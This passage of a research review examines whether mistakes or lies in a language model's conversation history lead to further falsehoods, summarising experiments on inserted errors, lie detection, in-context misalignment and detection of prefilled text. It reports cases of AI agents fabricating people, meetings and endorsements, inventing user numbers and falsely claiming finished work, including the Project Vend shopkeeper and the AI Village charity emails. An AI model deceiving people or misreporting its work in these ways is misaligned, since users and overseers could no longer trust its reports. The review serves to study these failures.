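The same three models also lost accuracy on 43 spatial reasoning problems. With two inserted mistakes, GPT-4.1 fell from 46% to 17%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 65% to 38%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 85% to 79%. Gemini reasons before it answers, so reasoning doesn't always prevent earlier mistakes from affecting a model's answers. The results probably differ from the running sum because an earlier answer to the same question is relevant evidence. A model that gives weight to its past work has some reason to keep that answer, particularly if the text presents it as reliable. *Same Evidence, Different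 Answers* (2026) describes one such test, in which the inserted turn presents the wrong result as a "checked calculation".

The models' wrong answers mostly repeated the mistakes inserted earlier in the conversation. Nam and colleagues tested seven open models on difficult science questions with four options. After ten inserted mistakes, 75% to 99% of the models' wrong answers were identical to the inserted one, compared with a third if a model picked at random among the three wrong options. The baseline conversations had no earlier turns, so the drop in accuracy could partly reflect the longer text, but length can't explain why the models chose that particular wrong option.

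The models also became more uniform in their answers. Nam and colleagues asked each of 50 questions 50 times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attempts that gave option i. Entropy is 2 bits if all four options are equally common and 0 if every attempt gives the same answer. For Qwen3 4B, it fell from 0.783 with no inserted mistake to 0.149 with two and 0.017 with ten. A single question would have the first value if the attempts split 77 to 23 between two answers, and the second if they split about 98 to 2. Nam and colleagues describe this as rising confidence, even when the inserted answer is wrong. But inserted correct answers narrowed the range almost as much (to 0.150 after two), so the models were converging on whatever the conversation already contained.

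Training can partly reduce the problem. When Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with inserted mistakes, accuracy after such mistakes was 43% higher than with ordinary training. The gains did not reliably carry over to live conversations, where the models had to correct their own wrong answers. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. Models they trained to fix artificial errors were much worse at fixing their own, and often repeated a mistake after catching it. Inserted errors may therefore be an imperfect substitute for natural ones.

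### Conversations with the model's own mistakes

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) let the models make their own mistakes in *Old Habits Die Hard*. Using three open-weight models and six datasets, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and dataset. Two datasets contain factual questions, two contain requests that a model might refuse, and two test sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who insists on a wrong answer. Simhi and colleagues sorted the questions so that each resembled the one before it, to imitate a conversation that stays on topic.

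They then described each conversation as a chain with two states, depending on whether the behaviour was present or absent in a turn. For TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the averages were:

| Previous answer | Next answer wrong | Next answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 44% | 56% |
| Correct | 32% | 68% |

Simhi and colleagues call any wrong answer a hallucination, whatever the reason for it. If the previous answer made no difference, the two rows would be identical, and the chance of a wrong answer after a wrong one plus the chance of a correct answer after a correct one would equal 1. This sum is the *trace* of the table. Here it is 0.44 + 0.68 = 1.12, which indicates some carryover.

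The trace also determines how long the chain remembers. Its second eigenvalue is the trace minus 1, or 0.12, and the gap between a conversation that has just had a wrong answer and one that has just had a correct answer shrinks by that factor every turn:

gap after n turns = 0.12ⁿ

The gap is 12 percentage points on the next turn, 1.4 on the one after, and less than 0.2 on the third. In both cases the error rate returns to its long-run level of 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.56), or about 36%. In a chain like this, the effect of a lapse fades within a few turns, far from the permanent collapse that Nardo predicted. Simhi and colleagues found that answers two and three turns back still had a small effect, so the effect actually lasts a little longer than the simple chain implies.

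The mean trace across all six datasets was 1.31, but refusals raised this average a lot, with traces of 1.57 and 1.59. The two factual datasets had traces of only 1.12 and 1.13. Traces on these two were similar or lower for GPT-5 (1.02 on TriviaQA and 1.14 on the other) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.04 and 1.10).

### Could the order of the questions explain it?

Sorting questions by similarity puts hard ones next to each other, and this could produce carryover in a model with no memory at all. Suppose such a model gets 20% of answers wrong in half of the conversations, where the topics are easy, and 53% wrong in the other half. Over all conversations, the chance of an error after an error is

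(0.20² + 0.53²) / (0.20 + 0.53) ≈ 0.44

and the chance of an error after a correct answer is

(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.47 × 0.53) / (0.80 + 0.47) ≈ 0.32

These are exactly the TriviaQA figures. The error rates are invented, but a difference of that size between topics seems quite possible.

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the trace fell to 1.01 for TriviaQA and 1.00 for the other factual dataset. They conclude that carryover depends on a coherent conversation. That may be right, but shuffling also breaks up the clusters of hard questions, so a model without memory would give the same result. Alternating between two topics again removed the link they had found between the trace and the model's internal activity. This doesn't show which explanation is right either, because neighbouring questions then differ in both topic and difficulty.

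A better check compares answers to the same question after different preceding turns. Simhi and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, and the two probabilities added up to about 1.03 for both factual datasets. Most of the small carryover in factual errors therefore seems to come from the questions. The sums for refusal were 1.05 and 1.17, also far below the original traces, while those for sycophancy were 1.13 and 1.20. This isn't a full causal test, because the researchers held the question constant but not the turns before it. To test causation more directly, they could have kept the sorted order and replaced only the previous answer with a right or a wrong one.

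The geometric finding in the paper's title concerns the models' internal activity at the start of each answer. Simhi and colleagues averaged this activity over turns with the behaviour and turns without it, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors and 34 to 67 degrees for refusals. Larger angles went with larger traces (a correlation of 0.78), and when a model switched between states, its activity usually moved through only part of the angle. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap", but acknowledge that they haven't shown that the geometry causes the carryover. Shuffling the conversations removed most of the carryover but left the angles about the same, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

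### When the mistake has consequences

The question is harder to answer for agents, because they can change files and databases as well as write text. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But this estimate is based on finished transcripts, and an agent may also fail repeatedly because its first mistake is still in the database.

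In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an agent's recorded history separately from the effect of the error left in the system. They stopped agents at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value, and had another model take over. The new model got 66% of its next few entries right when given a note that truthfully described the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when given a neutral note of the same length. When they instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value, but left the wrong one in the system, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%.

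So an error in the history can be useful information. In the invented coding example, deleting the sentence "I ran the full test suite" would remove a falsehood from the transcript, but the program would still be untested. Admitting that in a later message would probably do more good than deleting the sentence.

### From errors to deception

The running-sum experiment is good evidence that mistakes in a conversation can cause new ones in models that answer without reasoning. But a wrong total misleads nobody, and the model may have been unable to tell that it was wrong. The new mistakes were also of the same kind as the old ones, and a model that keeps adding incorrectly after earlier addition mistakes might still answer a question about ibuprofen and warfarin honestly and accurately.

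Sycophancy comes closest to deception, because a model that agrees with a user's false claim may know the claim is false. In the dataset where the user insists on a wrong answer, the open models agreed 25% of the time when they had agreed in the previous turn, and 11% of the time otherwise. The trace was only 1.05 for GPT-5 and 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5. Simhi and colleagues also did not test whether the models knew the right answers.

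None of these experiments compares a lie with an innocent mistake, and that comparison is what a claim about deception requires. If errors alone make later errors more likely, a lie may do the same simply because it is a false statement. The part due to deception is

P(new falsehood | lie) − P(new falsehood | innocent error)

with everything else in the conversation the same. Suppose that a lie raises the rate of later falsehoods by 10 percentage points, and that a careless mistake of the same length raises it by 8. An experiment that compared the lie only with a true statement would report all 10 points as the effect of lying, when 8 of them would have followed from any error.

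## Does one falsehood turn into a lying character?

If a single lie can turn an honest assistant into a liar, we would expect the assistant in the hypothetical coding example to lie later about unrelated topics, such as ibuprofen, as well as about the tests.

### How far a lapse can spread

It helps to separate four degrees of spread:

1. The assistant repeats the false claim, or confirms it when asked.
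2. It invents new facts to support the claim, such as test output.
3. It is dishonest about unrelated matters, such as medicine.
4. It describes itself as a deceiver, for instance by telling the user that it enjoys lying.

The three views differ mainly on the last two.

| | Coherence | Character | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the claim | Yes | Yes | If admitting the truth is costly |
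| Invents support | Yes | Yes | If admitting the truth is costly |
| Lies about unrelated matters | No | Yes | Only where that lie also helps |
| Describes itself as a deceiver | No | Perhaps | No |

A model that has taken on a lying character might not describe itself as a liar, because most liars deny being liars. A model in the role of an open villain might boast about deceiving people, while one in the role of a con man would insist that it was honest. A model's answers about unrelated matters are therefore better evidence of its character than what it says about itself. However, most of the evidence on lies concerns models repeating an earlier falsehood or inventing support for it.

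### Standing by a lie

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models stand by their lies. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the same model got the question right under an ordinary prompt. After GPT-3.5 lied as instructed, they asked it 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?", each in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer could not affect another. GPT-3.5 stood by its lies more than 80% of the time, and more than 90% when the prompt also made it think the lie through first.

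This is weak evidence about the effect of the lie itself, because the instruction to lie was still in the conversation when the follow-up question came. Seven of the 16 instructions listed in the paper even tell the model to stay consistent with its first answer. Also, "yes" is the answer consistent with the lie for 12 of the 14 questions, so a model that always said "yes" would score 86%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 to lie without any instruction. The version trained on single false answers stood by its lies 47% of the time. The version trained on two-turn dialogues did so 100% of the time, but it had been trained to do this, since the second turn of those dialogues was a question from the same list of 14, followed by an answer that affirmed the lie. The 47% is more informative because it suggests that even a model trained to lie doesn't automatically defend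 its lies.

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, put more text between the lie and the follow-up question. They told five models to give misleading answers, keep track of them, and maintain the user's false belief. They then asked the models questions in general knowledge, translation and mathematics. Whenever a model lied, they had it write about an unrelated topic before asking a second question on the subject of its lie. The ranges below cover runs with the instruction in the system prompt and runs with it in the user's first message.

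| Model | Lied on the first question | Lied again on the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (system prompt only) | 71% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 42–53% | 73–81% |
| o1-preview (user message only) | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98–99% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–94% | 7% |

Llama and Gemini lied most readily, but they were also the quickest to stop. Although their earlier lie was in the context and they had been instructed to maintain it, they dropped it in more than nine cases out of ten. If these models had a strong tendency to stay coherent, they should have kept at least the original claim. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the models had difficulty both recalling the instruction and working out what would follow from the earlier lie.

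The persistence of o1 and GPT-4o is harder to interpret because they may simply have followed the instruction. Removing the instruction after the first lie would have shown how much the lie contributed to their persistence, but Vaugrante and colleagues didn't test this.

### Unrelated questions after a lie

Pacchiardi and colleagues' main result comes closer to the third degree of spread. They built a lie detector that never asks about the facts of the suspected lie. It puts 48 fixed yes/no questions to the model: 24 related to lying, 10 about facts such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and 14 that are ambiguous or nonsensical. With xᵢ = 1 if the model answers "yes" to question i and 0 if it answers "no", the detector computes

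P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

The weights w come from examples in which GPT-3.5 lied or told the truth as instructed. Pacchiardi and colleagues scored the detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored above 0.99 on topics absent from its training data.

A model that has just lied about one thing answers unrelated questions differently. The detector treats wrong answers to the factual questions as a sign of lying, which looks like the third degree of spread. There is also slight evidence of the fourth, since models that had just lied often answered "yes" when asked whether it sometimes feels good to lie. (Asked directly whether it had just lied, GPT-3.5 never admitted it.) But here too the instruction to lie was still in context, and the models may have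 kept lying because of it.

In some further tests, GPT-3.5 was told to lie about only one topic, such as geography. It gave wrong answers to 72% of questions on that topic and 27% of questions on other topics, compared with 9% when it was told to be honest. The extra 18 percentage points on other topics might be dishonesty that spread beyond the instruction, but the topics overlapped, so part of the difference may come from questions that belonged to two of them.

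Pacchiardi and colleagues also tried 16 ways of telling GPT-3.5 to lie only once. Most failed because the model either kept lying or never started. Two worked reasonably well. With one, the model lied on the first question 70% of the time and never on the second. With the other, it lied 90% of the time on the first question and 30% on the second. These two successes out of 16 may be partly due to luck, but they show that a lie in the conversation doesn't have to lead to another.

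In the most relevant test, nobody told the model to lie. GPT-3.5 played roles such as a pet shop salesperson who has to sell a breed with health problems, and it sometimes lied to the customer. When the detector used only the factual questions, its AUC was 0.53, close to chance. The AUC rose to 0.64 when the detector used the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so these may have shifted slightly, but rarely enough to change an answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that lying for a goal didn't alter the model's answers to unrelated factual questions.

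The ambiguous questions worked better in these role-plays, with an AUC of 0.81 when the detector had access to the probabilities. Something from the conversation evidently carried over, but it may have been the prompt rather than the lie, because the honest role-plays used different prompts that gave no reason to lie.

In another test, Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in conversations with models they had instructed or trained to be truthful. The models rarely lied afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the model treats such an answer as a truthful speaker's mistake. Models instructed to lie were also slow to change, and their rate of further lies fell below 10% only after 15 correct answers in the conversation.

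Both results fit the Bayesian account, in which one statement can do little to outweigh strong evidence about the speaker. They also suggest that the instructions and training influenced later honesty in these experiments more than any one false answer did.

### Many bad examples at once

Many bad answers may change a model's broader behavior even if one falsehood is too little evidence to do so. Afonin, Andriyanov and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025) by filling the prompts of three advanced models with harmful answers from a single narrow area, then asking about other things. With 64 examples, the models showed broad in-context misalignment, giving harmful answers to the unrelated questions in 2% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the examples. With 256 examples, the rate reached 58%.

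Afonin and colleagues also had the models reason step by step, then examined the reasoning that came before harmful answers. In 67.5% of these cases, the model justified its answer by taking on a reckless or dangerous persona. This is some of the most direct support for the character view, because the inference it proposes appears in the models' written reasoning. The figure covers only harmful answers, though, and a model's written justification may have played no part in its choice.

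Even with 64 bad examples, these models still gave acceptable answers to unrelated questions at least 83% of the time, which is also evidence against the idea that a single lapse is enough to produce a lying character. Bigelow and colleagues' S-shaped curve suggests that the first example has very little effect. A harmful answer also isn't necessarily a lie, and the size of the effect depends on how the prompt presents the examples.

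Other results are mixed. The researchers who found that training on insecure code makes models broadly harmful couldn't reproduce the effect with examples in a prompt. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in a prompt can change behaviour broadly, but that sets of examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names did not. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) found that after a long transcript in which the assistant acts disreputably, a model often lies in the next turn.

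There is also a dispute about whether "character" is the right word for what spreads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied models trained on narrow harmful data. They measured how far each test question was from the training data, using the original model's internal activity:

distance = 1 − cos(activity on the question, average activity on the training prompts)

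The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to act out an evil persona showed no such trend. Li and colleagues therefore reject the idea that training on bad data switches a model to an evil persona.

Their result is about training, but the comparison would work just as well within a conversation. A researcher could ask questions increasingly unrelated to the false claim about the tests, starting with code reviews, then office software, then medicine. If the model has inferred that the speaker is deceitful, it should be about equally dishonest on all of them. If dishonesty spreads by similarity, it should decrease as the topics become less related, and perhaps be absent from the answers to the medical questions.

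### Escalation over a long project

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a consulting project for a start-up, with 14 tasks that build on one another, as tasks in real work usually do. One model did the work and a second supervised it. Each task had a 50% chance of including an event that added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw their funding. A third model then read the whole record and marked which steps were deceptive. Across 11 models with 20 runs each, the share of deceptive steps ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.

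Xu and colleagues report "chains of deception", in which small deviations escalate into fabrication. In their main example, Qwen3-235B cited documents from an earlier task without explaining where they came from. The supervisor approved the work, and in the next step the model attributed 33% of customer losses to a specific cause and cited a file that doesn't contain that figure.

The example doesn't show that the first step caused the second. Xu and colleagues say the loose citation wasn't deceptive, so the chain contains only one lie. That lie also came just after the board demanded proof that the product was ready for large companies, and pressure affects deception in this simulation. DeepSeek-V3.1's deception rate rose from 21% in runs with low-pressure events to 48% in runs with critical ones. To test whether the first step caused the second, a researcher could correct the citation and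 let the model continue from there under the same pressure.

The models with more deceptive steps also took longer to finish (a correlation of 0.72). This correlation compares different models with one another, so it doesn't show that a model's lies pile up over time. Xu and colleagues think weaker models need more attempts to satisfy the supervisor and are more likely to deceive along the way.

The auditor's judgments may also exaggerate the pattern. It found deception in 64% of GPT-4o's steps when it could read the whole record, and in 51% when it saw only the step after each event. Xu and colleagues take such differences as evidence that some deception is visible only over a longer stretch, which is plausible because a contradiction needs two statements. But an auditor that has just read about one lie may also be quicker to judge the next mistake a lie, and under its rules, deviations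 related to a pressure event already counted as deliberate. Three human experts agreed fairly well with its verdicts on a sample of 155 steps (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Even if we take this deception at face value, all of it concerns the project. Nobody asked the models about anything else, so we can't tell from the simulation whether their dishonesty would have spread to other topics.

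### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a case from real use. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves. On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, the agent threatened to find another supplier. Overnight it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional family's address in *The Simpsons*.

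The next morning the agent told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent emailed Anthropic's security team several times. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place. According to the notes, someone had altered the agent to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop normally.

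One falsehood clearly led to others here, but they all belonged to the same story, in which the agent was a person who met other people on business. Anthropic mentions no resulting dishonesty about prices, stock or payments. On the scale above, the episode went no further than invented support. It is also doubtful that the agent was deceiving anyone for a purpose, since customers would soon notice that no one in a blazer had arrived.

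The ending fits the coherence view fairly well. By then the record contained both the agent's claim to be human and the employees' proof that it wasn't. The invented meeting reconciled the two, so the episode ended with another falsehood instead of the retraction one might have expected. The prompt may have helped start the episode, because it called the agent "a digital agent" but also gave it a name and a home office. That resembles the improvisation account of o3's laptop. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered, but the recovery shows that such a collapse isn't always permanent.

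Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, also titled *Project Vend*, covers newer models and describes no second episode of this kind. It does describe the shopkeeper and another agent, its "CEO", chatting through the night until their messages were about "eternal transcendence". Long exchanges between models can evidently escalate without an initial lie, so when false claims grow over a long conversation, the first falsehood may not be the cause.

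### How a rejection became an endorsement

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and a shared chat pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude models there promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal meant the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this "validated" it and counted as "social proof".

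The claim then grew over dozens of emails to other charities. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection letter it received, but later wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Its notes, which are part of every prompt it receives, contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in any of the agents' reasoning.

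A second batch of emails casts doubt on whether the first false claim caused the rest. The same agents later promoted a puzzle game to journalists, this time without a misleading note to begin with. Most of them started out accurately, but after five to ten emails they were inventing user numbers, testimonials and teachers who used the game in class. The original misreading probably determined which falsehoods the agents told about Heifer, but they could start telling falsehoods without it.

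The false claims in both batches made the product look better, so they fit the concealment view better than the shopkeeper's blazer does. Before inventing some user numbers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noted only that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance". A simpler explanation is that promotional emails usually contain endorsements and impressive numbers, so a model writing one will include them whether or not they are real. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only truthful emails, but it sent just seven, and some of the Claude models were also still accurate after seven.

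It is unclear whether the agents became more deceptive in general or only elaborated on one false story. They embellished the Heifer claim and invented other selling points, all for the same pitch. Some of them also exaggerated their results in unrelated projects. For example, Sonnet 3.7 reported sending emails and setting up web pages for an online shop when it had done neither. But these were separate occasions, and a general tendency to overstate success would explain them even if the Heifer emails had no influence.

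### The missing experiment

Pacchiardi and colleagues' role-play experiment is the only one of these in which a model told a single lie without being told to and then answered unrelated factual questions. The lying hardly spread to those answers, but the experiment used one old model, ten factual questions and an assigned role. No study seems to have tried this with an ordinary assistant and compared the results with an honest version of the same conversation.

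Such a study would have to start with lies that the model tells unprompted, such as false reports of finished work. The researcher would copy each conversation at that point into three versions, one with the lie, one with an honest statement and one with an innocent mistake, all of the same length. In each version, the researcher would then ask questions that the model answers correctly in a fresh conversation, some close to the original topic and others further from it. Each question would need its own copy of the conversation, as in Pacchiardi and colleagues' tests, so that one answer can't influence the next. To test the concealment view as well, the researcher should include some questions that give the model a reason to lie and some that don't.

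The number of answers needed depends on how large the effect is. For a false-answer rate of p₁ after the honest statement and p₂ after the lie, a standard approximation for the number of independent answers per version is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In the earlier invented example, one falsehood raised the chance of another from 2.5% to 11.7%. A study would need about 120 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A rise from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140, which are still easy to collect from a language model. Collecting enough different lies is harder, but the study needs them because a thousand questions after the same lie would mostly show the effect of that particular lie.

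## How much of the effect comes from the way the test is built?

In most experiments on deception so far, either a researcher wrote the first falsehood or the prompt still contained an instruction to lie when the researcher asked the follow-up question. Sceptics conclude that these experiments mostly measure how well a model takes direction.

### The sceptical view

When a test inserts a lie that the model didn't produce and might never have produced, the model's next reply is poor evidence about models that lie unaided. Many prompts also encourage the model to continue in the same way. A list of questions and answers that ends with an empty answer implicitly requests another answer of the same kind, and some prompts include an explicit request. Since developers train assistants to follow prompts, a model that complies is only following instructions, which doesn't show that it has become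 dishonest.

The 2023 test on gpt-3.5-turbo fits this view. With continuation cues, the model gave wrong answers after far fewer bad examples than without them.

Researchers can test this view by keeping the bad text but removing the invitation. If the view is right, the effect should disappear.

### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, ran this test on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave the model a prompt containing eight harmful answers from one narrow area, either risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports, and then asked about something else. One version presented the answers as demonstrations, each following its question, and ended with an open slot for the next response. The other version left out the questions and quoted the same answers word for word as excerpts from documents to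 consult.

They repeated this with ten different sets of eight answers in each area and asked 64 questions after each set. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded incoherent replies.

| Harmful answers about | Misaligned replies after demonstrations | After documents | Difference in points |
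|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded rates.)

All ten sets showed a difference in the same direction in both areas. The harm also spread well beyond the original topic. On 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime, the rates after demonstrations were still 28.6% and 31.4%. One question came from a user who felt isolated after moving abroad. After demonstrations, Gemini told the user to cut off all contact with friends and family back home. After documents, it suggested learning a few basic phrases of the language.

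In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful advice with false beliefs, which are closer to this report's subject. Demonstrations raised misaligned replies by 16.4 points more than documents did. The researchers counted misaligned replies rather than false ones, so it is unclear how often the falsehoods led to new falsehoods.

To find out what makes demonstrations so effective, they presented one set of eight finance answers in several ways:

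| Presentation | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout is not enough to produce the effect, since it had almost no effect when a label marked the examples as bad or as somebody else's cases. Adding a request for imitation to otherwise inert documents produced the most harmful prompt of all, but the request was harmless without bad content to imitate. When Liu and colleagues combined it with safe documents of the same length, the rate was 0%, compared with 54.3% for harmful documents in both areas.

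### Bad answers in the assistant's own turns

Liu and colleagues also built genuine multi-turn histories, in which the harmful answers appeared as the assistant's own earlier responses rather than in a log pasted into a user's message. In a second kind of history, the same answers appeared as the output of a software tool the model had called. Half of the histories of each kind ended with an instruction to follow the pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of the earlier responses. They also tested Grok 4.1, a model from xAI.

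| Model and area | Assistant history, no cue | Assistant history, cue | Tool history, no cue | Tool history, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The first column of results comes closest to a natural lapse and is the best evidence for the sceptics. Even after a series of harmful answers in its own turns, a model almost always answered unrelated questions normally. Gemini's 4.8% is 5 replies out of 105, which could be a small real effect or chance.

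This is hard to explain on the character view, because several reckless answers should be strong evidence that the speaker is reckless. A defender could reply that, as in Bigelow and colleagues' S-shaped curve, a few examples matter only once something else in the prompt, here the cue, has made a reckless speaker more probable. That may well be right, but it would also mean that a single lapse in an ordinary conversation has almost no effect on what the model says about unrelated topics.

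The results for Grok don't fit the sceptical view so neatly. Liu and colleagues measure how much the apparent author matters with

Γ = (assistant history with cue − without) − (tool history with cue − without)

A model that is only following the instruction should follow it equally whether the earlier answers appear as its own or in a tool history, so Γ, the gap between the two cases, should be near zero. Γ was 2.9 points in finance and 0.0 in sports for Gemini, and 34.3 points in finance and 17.1 in sports for Grok. Although the instruction and the harmful answers were the same in both cases, Grok continued the pattern mostly when the answers appeared to be its own. In one reply to a tool history, it wrote that it had to decline to continue the pattern.

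The statistical support for this difference is borderline. The 95% intervals exclude zero, but the p-values after correction for multiple tests are 0.094 and 0.063. The test compared only seven groups of questions, so even a perfectly consistent result would barely have passed the usual threshold of 0.05.

A human rater who checked a sample of these replies found that the judge model had been too lenient. The rater marked all 11 sampled Gemini replies to histories with a cue as misaligned, while the judge marked only 2. The rater marked none of the 16 sampled replies to histories without a cue as misaligned, so the cue probably makes a larger difference than the table shows.

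### What the sceptics can and can't conclude

Liu and colleagues caution that ordinary instruction following would produce the same interaction, because a model that follows the pattern it is shown should give harmful replies after a harmful pattern but not after a safe one. Demonstrations and documents also give the model different tasks, so the experiment measures the effect of treating text as behaviour to continue rather than the effect of one isolated cue. Assistant and tool histories differ in structure as well as author. In an open-weight model, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the harmful cases, but shifting the model's activity along that pattern didn't reliably change its behaviour.

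The effect didn't appear in every model either. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies after either demonstrations or documents, but this small screening test had only 32 replies per version, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The test could therefore have missed an effect almost as large as Grok's, which was 10.9% after finance demonstrations in a larger test. A range of open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference, even with up to 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

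The effect of the number of examples is also unclear. Afonin and colleagues, whose prompts had the same demonstration format, found that broad misalignment was more common with 256 examples than with 64. But for Gemini in finance, the rate fell from about 40% with two to eight examples to 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. This result comes from a single set of examples, so their content or the length of the prompt may explain the decline.

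Even if instruction following explains the whole effect, it can still do harm, because models are often asked to carry on from earlier work in ordinary use, for instance when one agent takes over another's half-finished task. Liu and colleagues also had a search system fetch a mix of safe and harmful documents for questions about finance and sports. When they presented the documents as evidence in the prompt, 1.0% and 2.6% of Gemini's answers were unsafe. When they instructed the model to follow the documents' behaviour, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%.

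A higher-priority instruction can override a request to continue the pattern. About half of Gemini's replies were misaligned when it was directly asked to continue. When a system message marked the same text as untrusted evidence, none of 105 replies was misaligned in either area. We would expect this if Gemini's behaviour depends mainly on which instruction it follows.

The findings also cover only misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They don't show whether a model would repeat a false claim or invent support for it. In the hypothetical coding example, the user's request to see the test output assumes the assistant's claim is true, but doesn't ask the assistant to keep making things up. These results suggest that the assistant would usually answer the question about ibuprofen and warfarin honestly, but it might still invent the test output.

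### Can a model tell that a turn isn't its own?

Sceptics also point out that the model did not write the inserted lie, which matters more if the model can tell. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested whether models could recognise inserted text, using 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across all seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

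They chose trivial preferences because a model that rejects an inserted plan to take over the world may simply object to the plan, without noticing that somebody else wrote it. The inserted text argued for or against the model's usual preference, and came in three kinds:

- the beginning of its reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence
- the first 25 or so words of its answer
- a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for a final answer

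Experiments on lapses mostly use complete earlier turns. In the main tests, the tested model had written the inserted text on request in a separate session, so the style wasn't entirely foreign.

Wang and colleagues measured two things. *Detection* means that the model, when asked afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its text, answers "not me". *Resistance* means that its reply moves away from the inserted position, whether or not the model reports anything suspicious. These are the results for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text went against its preference:

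| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but still followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

There were no false alarms. When all the text really was its own, Opus 4.5 never answered "not me".

These rates are closer to a minimum than to the model's full ability, because the model had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Under the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning, but this doesn't show that it recognises its own thoughts, because the format gave it an easy clue. Outsiders can't write into a closed model's real private reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the text between visible reasoning tags in the answer. Opus 4.5 rarely produces such tags for casual questions, and when it explained why it suspected inserted reasoning, it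 cited an odd structure in 97% of cases.

Complete earlier turns remained harder to detect. The paper reports balanced accuracy,

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("me" | own text) + P("not me" | inserted text)]

where 50% is no better than chance. With the better prompts, this rose to about 70% for complete turns. If false alarms stayed at zero, that would mean the model detected about 40% of them.

### Detection and resistance

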